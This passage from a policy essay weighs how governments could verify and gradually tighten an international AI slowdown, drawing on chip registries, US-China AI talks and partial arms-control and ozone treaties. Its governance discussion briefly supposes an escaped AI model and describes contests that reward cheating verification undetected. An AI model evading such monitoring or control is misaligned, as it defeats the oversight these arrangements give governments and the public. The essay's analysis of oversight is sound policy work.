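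The existing research also solves only parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers a way to record what declared chips did, but does not cover undeclared chips or which uses to allow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) examines chips that could report how much compute or what data a developer used, without revealing the model's weights. But new chips take years to design and produce, and a rival might suspect that the manufacturer had hidden a flaw in them.

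Researchers need expensive hardware to test these ideas. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good test cluster perhaps tens of millions. IFP wants companies, charities and the government to share the cost and to build a pilot data centre in which outsiders can verify all the work. It also proposes prizes. An earlier industry competition paid over $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs, and entrants sped them up by an average of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category.

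In a more ambitious contest, each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements. Teams would win money for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP concedes that no contest could match the efforts of a major intelligence service, but this one would expose weak designs before governments relied on them.

This research would have some use even without a treaty. For example, AI companies could check that competitors had left dangerous virology data out of model training, without seeing one another's secrets. Its main value for a slowdown is that it makes narrower rules possible. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, so a plan to slow some kinds of AI research could turn into a plan to stop nearly all of it.

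### Building up the government first

Officials also need to understand what inspectors tell them. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI, and has proposed a staff of 184. Marsh wants Congress to set up a small committee for about two years that could summon the heads of AI companies and demand confidential information.

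In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make the broadest case for this kind of preparation. They think that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its dangers well, and that a government needs years to build the institutions to regulate it. They conclude that governments should avoid restricting AI until the need is clear, but should spend almost any amount on information and expertise now, even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing.

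The measures they favour would place little burden on companies. By their account, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better government hiring and more testing of models.

One objection to early restrictions is that lawmakers are bad at predicting technology. For example, a 2024 California bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. A chip registry with a fixed performance threshold could go out of date in the same way, so officials should be able to change the threshold without a new law.

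Marsh agrees with Winter and Bullock on most of the preparation, but a slowdown plan also needs rules that take effect in time. If an intelligence explosion lasted a year, a government with excellent experts but no legal powers might spend most of that year passing a law. As a partial solution, Winter and Bullock suggest that lawmakers write conditional rules in advance. These would restrict nobody until a specified event occurred, but lawmakers would have to predict which event should trigger them.

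### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have begun some of the diplomacy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. China's Commerce Ministry then confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

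*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the presidents met in Washington that week but made no formal AI agreement. On November 10, Bessent said the talks would cover superintelligence, including how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the planned channel as a way to send rapid warnings. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

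Talks take few resources, and a warning about an escaped model could be valuable even without any limit on AI. IFP also proposes using them to discuss which verification methods each side would accept, so that engineers don't spend years on equipment that the other government rejects. But because the talks are part of the trade consultations, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

Another reason to talk, according to the former officials Chow interviewed, is that Washington can learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefits the United States even if the talks fail. It also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible, and American officials a reason to worry about what they reveal in return.

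### Is preparation harmless?

The benefit of preparing for a deal depends on the chance that governments will want one. By Lifland's estimates, a great future is 32 percentage points more likely under Plan A than in a race. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both governments try to make a deal, and preparation raises their chance of success from 40% to 70%. Preparation then adds

0.1 × 0.3 × 32 ≈ 1 percentage point.

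A 10% chance of a ten-point loss from misuse would cancel the whole gain of about one point. If governments were three times as likely to want a deal, the gain would be about three points. Someone who thinks a deal is unlikely therefore has to look closely at how governments might misuse the preparations.

A government could use a chip registry to compete in the AI race. IFP lists its registry among measures to extend America's lead over China, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, promotes one alongside export controls and "geofencing", which would disable chips that enter unauthorised countries. A government could also use a map of a rival's data centres to choose targets for sabotage. A registry is easier to pass because American officials might want it for these reasons even if they never intended to make a deal. But Chinese officials who saw it as a weapon would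 have more reason to hide chips and buy from domestic suppliers, as they do under export controls.

A more capable government could also regulate badly. Winter and Bullock admit that regulators who are given new tools may overuse them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that better testing and information give officials little power to abuse. They chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, partly because they think the US government has already abused such powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Marsh also accepts that hiring experts could lead to bad rules or help the executive branch take control of the AI industry, but he considers this a minor risk, partly because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups. His judgement may therefore not hold for other governments that install the same equipment.

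### Would governments keep the privacy rules?

The most serious objection concerns surveillance. Plan A includes rules under which AI companies would not store certain customers' conversations. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls these rules "completely detachable" from the rest of the plan, and a commenter explains why governments would detach them. Together, their argument has four premises:

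1. To check the deal, governments need physical access to the computers that run almost all AI, and people will come to use AI for almost everything.
2. The privacy rules do nothing to slow AI, so the deal would work just as well without them.
3. The governments that run the system would gain power by dropping the rules.
4. Nobody else has both a reason to stop them and the power to do so.

The commenter thinks that every plan for controlling AI without concentrating power has a nearly identical version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that those people would always prefer that version. On this view, the privacy rules would be among the first parts they dropped.

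Plan A's numbers support the first premise. According to the essay, the plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing under a strict no-storage rule, 100 million under a weaker version and 100 billion with no such rule. At those limits, the strict rule would cover about a millionth of the computing. Another commenter replies that the US government can already, in theory, read conversations that pass through large commercial data centres. But officials must now give a company a reason, true or false, to get its records, and direct access would remove that step.

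The second premise is only partly true. Neither country would let the other's inspectors into its data centres without protection for its companies' secrets, so a deal needs some privacy. But the network-tap system is designed for cases where a company and its government may be working together. It protects both from the foreign inspectors, but does not protect a customer from the customer's own government. It could even leave customers with less privacy, because the operator has to keep a full record of the traffic for as long as inspectors might ask about it, including conversations that a no-storage rule would have required it to delete.

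One commenter disputes the last two premises, expecting AI companies in several countries to compete for customers by proving that they don't spy on them. The commenter also expects that European governments sharing an AI service would want to check that the others weren't reading their secrets. The essay's author doubts that foreigners could use such a service, or that these governments care enough about privacy to compete over it.

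Kokotajlo accepts that the United States and China might begin with Plan A and later drop its privacy rules. But he argues that Plans B, C and D would concentrate power more, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He thinks only a full halt could plausibly be less worrying. He adds that Plan A would still work if the no-storage rule covered a much larger share of computing.

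This reply, like the team's reply to Krier, depends on governments adopting all of Plan A, so the critics' argument is stronger against monitoring alone.

### Chip rules as ordinary regulation

Alexander thinks talk of a surveillance state is exaggerated. The United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in a similar way to how Plan A would regulate chips. Factories and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how strictly they are regulated.

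Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and many weak chips are a poor substitute for one. Alexander also points out that AI companies already monitor their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police.

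The comparison with drugs works well for a chip registry, which records equipment belonging mostly to large companies, but less well for monitoring what the chips do. Pharmacies have to enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can search, and an equivalent database for AI would contain the questions people asked AI systems. Alexander also concedes that a government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as its ban on new models whose weights anyone can download, without the parts that spread it.

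### What to record and who should keep it

A system that records less can do less harm if no agreement is reached. The UN brief notes that inspectors could verify the location of compute either roughly or precisely, and a rough location is enough to show which country has the chips. Other checks can also be more or less intrusive.

| What the system records | What inspectors learn | How a government could misuse it |
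|---|---|---|
| Owner and rough location of each chip | Where large-scale training is possible | To tighten export controls or look for sabotage targets |
| Power use or volume of traffic | Whether the chips are probably training or running models | To learn how busy a company is, but little about its users |
| Fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the originals | Whether a sample of the work matches what the operator declared | To read the originals, if it can force the operator to hand them over |
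| Full text of questions and answers | Whether anyone broke almost any rule on AI use | To watch what people say and do |

Less intrusive checks are also easier to evade. IFP notes that training and inference draw power in different patterns, but that a cheater might be able to disguise one as the other. Limiting the cables between racks reveals nothing about users, but its effectiveness depends on how well developers can compress their updates. Governments could combine several such checks before resorting to reading content.

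The network-tap system is meant to let inspectors check for new kinds of violation without changing the hardware. This flexibility is useful when a treaty changes, but a government could also use it to search for political speech. A safer version would lock the list of permitted questions into the equipment and require both countries to approve any change, but inspectors would then be slower to respond to a new way of cheating.

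Operators could also delete most records quickly, because random checks work just as well if inspectors choose their samples within a week and the operator then destroys the rest. A domestic law would have to forbid the government from using the records for other purposes. Independent auditors would have to confirm the deletion, since the foreign inspectors have no reason to care whether the records are deleted.

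If only America's export-control office holds the registry, China will probably treat it as part of the chip war. An independent body could instead hold the detailed records and give both governments only the totals for each country. But the registry would then be less useful to American officials for stopping smuggling, which is why they wanted one.

The registry has to start early because its coverage improves with every year of sales. Taps and other monitoring equipment don't need to collect anything before an agreement. Engineers can test them on clusters that don't process customer data, and governments can wait to install them until they have signed an agreement that includes the privacy rules.

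## What partial treaties led to

Governments have signed incomplete agreements about dangerous technologies before. The results are the best available evidence on whether part of an AI slowdown plan would do harm while in force, and whether it would lead to the rest of the plan or replace it. Each agreement has to be compared with no agreement, not with the better treaty negotiators failed to get.

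### A ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. According to Cross (2021), American officials had never expected the Soviet Union to allow inspections, and the chief American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement".

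At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of its plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, outsiders learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

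The Biological Weapons Convention probably did not cause the Soviet programme to expand. The programme dated from 1928, and the decision to enlarge it came before the signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling behind and found that the leadership would pay for genetic engineering if he presented it as a weapon. Some defence officials thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear ones, but they lost the argument. Zilinskas thinks President Nixon may have strengthened their case by ending the American programme in November 1969.

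Historians disagree about how much Soviet distrust of Nixon mattered. After his announcement, American agencies kept using a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Zilinskas considers distrust of the American renunciation an important factor, whatever its source. The Soviet military's records are still classified, and the scientists who have talked about the Soviet programme were too junior to know how their leaders made the decision.

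Without the convention, the United States would probably still have had no offensive programme, and the Soviet Union a very large one. The convention may have made Western governments less watchful, but nobody has measured that effect. It also gave them grounds for complaint once the defectors had talked. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed to open its military sites, but by 1996 the talks had collapsed because its negotiators kept stalling.

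The convention has never had inspectors. A ten-year effort to add verification collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When governments banned biological weapons, genetic engineering was about to make them more useful, so the reward for cheating was growing. An unmonitored limit on AI training would have a similar weakness, and the reward for secretly training a forbidden model would also grow as methods improved.

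### Nuclear tests move underground

In 1961 and 1962, after an informal moratorium broke down, the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than 240 nuclear explosions. Fallout was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. Both governments said they wanted to end all tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which can look like earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed that August with Britain, therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

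From 1964 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out almost 1,200 nuclear tests, about twice as many as in all the years before, nearly all of them underground. So the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons. It did largely end the fallout from the two countries' tests, although France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

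Critics of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty usually argue that it removed the pressure for a full ban. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and only 16% did in 1964. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never come into force. But the Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully between the two polls, and civil rights and then Vietnam were taking up many activists' attention. The polls can't separate the treaty's effects from those of everything else.

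It is also unclear whether a full ban was achievable. The two sides disagreed about how inspectors would work as well as how many inspections to allow, and a full ban would have been hard to get through the US Senate. Still, the gap between three inspections and seven looks small, and some participants later regretted not closing it. If the alternative to the partial ban was no treaty, there would probably have been more years of testing like 1962. The partial ban therefore clearly benefited public health, and at worst it set arms control back modestly.

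### Limits on launchers but not on warheads

SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years from 1972. The Soviet Union could keep up to 1,618 on land and the United States 1,054, with separate limits for submarines. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

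| | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, SALT I signed | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| 1979, SALT II signed | about 9,200 | about 5,000 |
| 1990, the year before START | about 10,600 | about 10,300 |

The first two rows are American estimates. The last row gives declared figures, which follow START's own counting rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. They still show that the number of warheads rose quickly while the number of launchers barely changed.

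A limit on launchers gives each side a reason to put more warheads on every missile. Some historians argue that the Nixon administration wanted to shift the arms race towards technology, where America was ahead. But American engineers had tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1968, before the talks began, partly to get past Soviet missile defences. Both countries would almost certainly have deployed multiple warheads without SALT I, and the Soviet Union might have put them on more missiles. It is uncertain how many more, because Soviet construction had begun to slow before the agreement. A companion treaty signed the same day limited missile defences, which removed one reason to build more warheads.

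Henry Kissinger, who negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which missiles carried multiple warheads. He had in mind the mistake of deploying such missiles without first trying seriously to ban them. Once both sides had them, neither wanted to give them up, and satellite images showed how many launchers there were but not how many warheads were inside each missile.

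Better algorithms would let developers get around a cap on AI training operations, much as multiple warheads let the United States and the Soviet Union get around the limit on launchers, but faster. The number of American warheads grew by about 7% a year between 1972 and 1979, and the number of Soviet warheads by about 10%. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite implies that each training operation achieves three times as much as it did the year before.

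### From SALT to START

People who favour starting small often cite the agreements that followed. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rivals accept gradual limits more readily than sudden ones, and notes that the superpowers agreed first on ceilings and only later on verified reductions. It suggests that the Soviets accepted a freeze that locked in a small American advantage, and that Chinese AI companies might do the same. In fact, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missiles but left America ahead in warheads and bombers, so each government could tell its public that it had done well.

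Reductions came slowly after SALT I. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on it. Both countries mostly kept to it until 1986. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles and, for the first time, to let each other's inspectors watch. START, signed in 1991, required each side to cut to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and allowed twelve kinds of on-site inspection. The United States and Russia reached that level in 2001, 29 years after SALT I. Their combined limit of 12,000 was still well above the roughly 8,200 warheads they had in 1972.

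SALT I made START easier in some practical ways. Both sides agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them, and they created a permanent commission where officials could settle complaints in private. American and Soviet negotiators had also spent two decades arguing over what counted as a launcher by the time START was signed in 1991.

But START also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted inspections that earlier leaders had refused. He might have signed something like START without SALT, though negotiators would probably have taken longer to write it. SALT seems to have prepared both governments to use a political opportunity that it did not create.

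### Partial cuts that became a phase-out

The fastest-growing agreement was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten more years. It left out several other harmful chemicals.

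These cuts were too small. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so halving emissions slows their build-up without stopping it. Scientists estimated at the time that emissions of the most common CFC would have to fall by about 85% just to keep the amount in the air stable. If governments had stopped at these cuts, the ozone layer would have kept thinning.

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol met again in London in June 1990, 33 months after signing it, and agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. They also added two of the chemicals the original treaty had left out and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996. Every country has since joined, and together they have ended about 99% of the use of the chemicals the protocol controls.

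A 2009 simulation by NASA scientists estimated that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been lost by 2065 if nobody had restricted CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. This overstates the loss in a world without the protocol, because some governments and companies would have acted anyway. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Some economists argue that the early cuts were no larger than countries would have made in their own interest. The case that the protocol made a difference is stronger for the later cuts and for developing countries, many of which joined only after the London amendment offered them money.

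The Montreal Protocol also did some harm, because many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase those down too, under the same protocol.

### Do small measures weaken support for large ones?

The test ban raised the suspicion that a small success makes people less willing to demand a large one. Psychologists call this effect crowding out and have tested it in experiments, mostly on climate policy.

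Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six such experiments in 2019. The large measure was a carbon tax, usually described as $40 a ton. The small one was a "nudge", in which electricity companies would sign customers up for green energy unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

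| Comparison | Participants | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone, or tax and nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
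| Order varied, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The effect varies a lot, and three of the differences (72 to 63%, 46 to 38% and 70 to 60%) are each too small to rule out chance. Taken together, the results point clearly in one direction, though the average effect is fairly small, at 0.3 standard deviations. A nudge about pensions had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies. They seem to have treated the nudge as a cheaper way to deal with the same problem. The effect also appeared among the policy-school graduates surveyed, over half of whom had worked on public policy, so expertise did not prevent it.

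In the last experiment, the researchers found two ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 72% when they told people how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% when they said the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, found something similar in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that he surveyed about 12,000 people and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. Those people were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. Werfel's explanation, as suggested by the title of his paper, *Household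 behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), is that people who felt they had done enough did not want the government to make them do more.

Later results are mixed. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that a message about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that the two kinds of measure compete for limited attention even when they would work well together.

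By contrast, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found that support for government action was about the same whether people had rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, or mostly or only government policies. They tested 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and more than 600 other Australians. In three American surveys of 1,037 to 2,461 people, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, reminding people of what they had already done for the climate increased their support for a carbon tax on companies and did not change their support for one on individuals. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, also found that such reminders rarely reduce support for climate policy, and do so only when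 its costs seem to fall on individuals rather than industry.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. Ghasemi and colleagues showed people ideas for saving energy, whereas the 2019 experiments let them choose a policy that seemed to deal with the problem at little cost. Crowding out seems most likely when the small measure looks like a substitute and the large one would cost respondents more. If so, it may depend on how campaigners present the small measure. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends describing it as a step towards a larger goal.

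All these experiments measure opinions, usually minutes after people read about a policy. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support* followed people through a real change, the introduction of England's five-pence charge. It found that people who came to like the charge over six months also tended to become more favourable to charges on plastic bottles and excess packaging. This is a correlation, and something else may have made those people more environmentally minded in general, but it is at least the opposite of crowding out. Sunstein (2023) goes further and says that no empirical evidence shows that measures aimed at individuals make systemic reform less likely. That is fair if it means that nobody has shown a nudge stopping a law, but too strong if it covers public support, which fell in several of the experiments.

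Nobody has run these experiments on AI policy. A transparency law looks similar to the nudge, since it requires no sacrifice from voters and seems to deal with the problem, while a limit on training could deprive them of better medicines and cheaper services. The research suggests that supporters of a chip registry should say plainly that it doesn't slow AI down. Doing so would probably lose the registry little support.

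### Spent political will

A first agreement can also weaken the next through the concessions politicians make to win support for it, an effect opinion polls don't measure. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 test ban on condition that the government continued vigorous underground testing and maintained its weapons laboratories. Those laboratories later became influential opponents of a full ban. After SALT I, Senator Henry Jackson, who thought the agreement too generous to Moscow, persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty give the two sides equal forces, which limited what the next negotiators could offer.

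President Carter approved the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, days before he signed SALT II in 1979, partly to win over sceptical senators. The Senate never approved the treaty, but the government later deployed 50 of the missiles.

AI companies could ask for a similar concession, such as a ban on stricter state laws, in return for accepting a reporting law. A later campaign would have to win back powers that the states now have. Campaigners also have limited time. One commenter on a LessWrong discussion of Plan A thinks that public momentum in recent weeks has favoured a complete halt, and asks why anyone would use it for something more complicated.

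But a partial treaty can also increase political will. The Montreal Protocol did, because companies that had invested in substitutes for CFCs wanted the old chemicals off the market. The chemical company DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in March 1988, after a scientific report on ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of worldwide limits made stopping less costly. A first AI law could build support in the same way if it created firms that sell monitoring equipment or safety testing. It could also create an industry of compliance consultants with no interest in stricter rules.

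### What helped agreements grow

Two of the four original agreements, SALT I and the Montreal Protocol, led to stronger ones that took effect and covered much of what the originals had left out. The test ban led to a fuller treaty that never came into force, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Four famous cases are far too few to give a probability for the completion formula, but the differences between them are useful.

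| Agreement | How others could check | How the parties could strengthen it | Gain from joining | Wait for a stronger agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Well above ground, poorly below it | No regular review, and three countries had a veto | Less fallout, whether or not a country joined | 33 years, and still not in force |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly at all | Reviews about every five years, by consensus | Few beyond the ban itself | None so far |
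| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites counted launchers | Expired after five years, with talks to continue | A limit on the rival's missiles | 19 years |
| Ozone, 1987 | Trade data and air samples | Scientific review at least every four years, and some votes bound everyone | Access to trade and, from 1990, money | Under 3 years |

Scheduled reviews helped only where governments had data to review. The Biological Weapons Convention has had regular conferences since 1980, but without inspections the delegates could not determine whether anyone was cheating. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had new measurements of the ozone layer at each meeting, and a scientific assessment of how far their current targets fell short.

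Ozone negotiators also made it easy to act on what they learned. A two-thirds majority that included the largest users could tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, and the new limits bound every party without further ratification. By contrast, when a group of countries called a conference in 1991 to turn the 1963 test ban into a full ban, American and British opposition was enough to block the change.

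Independent air sampling, which needed no one's permission, later exposed cheating too. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost the right to trade in the controlled chemicals with members, so even governments that cared little about ozone had a reason to join. A chip registry could create a similar incentive if only registered buyers could get advanced chips, as Plan A proposes. A voluntary registry lacks this incentive because buyers lose nothing by staying out.

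These features may have contributed less to Montreal's success than they seem to. Replacing CFCs was a smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon, and only a few companies made them. Governments may have agreed easily on reviews and penalties because they already expected to succeed. No one can tell from four cases how much the Montreal rules would have achieved on a harder problem.

### How much time AI leaves

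The main difference between AI and these cases is that there may be little time for a second attempt. If governments signed a partial AI agreement in January 2027 and strengthened it as quickly as they did the Montreal Protocol, the stronger version would arrive in October 2029, some ten months after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research. At the pace of SALT and START, it would arrive in 2046.

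So a weak first agreement can lead to a stronger one soon enough only if it also slows AI, or if AI develops more slowly than forecast. In this example, the delay would have to be at least ten months. In Lifland's simulation, making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models delays AI by only about two months at that stage of development. A large cut in research compute might be enough, but governments willing to make one would already be willing to accept much more than a weak first agreement.

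Another answer is to write the later steps into the first agreement. The LessWrong post on slowdowns proposes that companies delay their next major release by two weeks and lengthen the delay by two weeks each time, up to a limit such as 12 weeks. If companies would otherwise release a model every five weeks, the first six releases would take 72 weeks instead of 30, without further negotiation. This schedule would not stop companies from using new models internally, but governments could gradually tighten a waiting period before internal use or a cap on research compute in the same way. Inaction usually helps whoever wants to delay tighter limits, but under this kind of agreement the limits would tighten unless the parties voted to stop.

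AI is also harder to measure than ozone or missile launchers. Satellites can find large data centres, as they found missile silos, but they can't show how capable a model is. The closest equivalent to sampling the air is testing a publicly available model, and companies can keep their best models private. An early agreement that included regular access for outside testers would therefore give later negotiators independent test results, which the delegates to the biological weapons conferences never had.

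Delay may be more dangerous for an AI agreement than it was in the slow cases. Warheads piled up in the 19 years between SALT I and START, but they did nothing by themselves, and both sides could still dismantle them in 2001. If governments allow superintelligence to arrive during a long negotiation, they may not get the chance to finish it.
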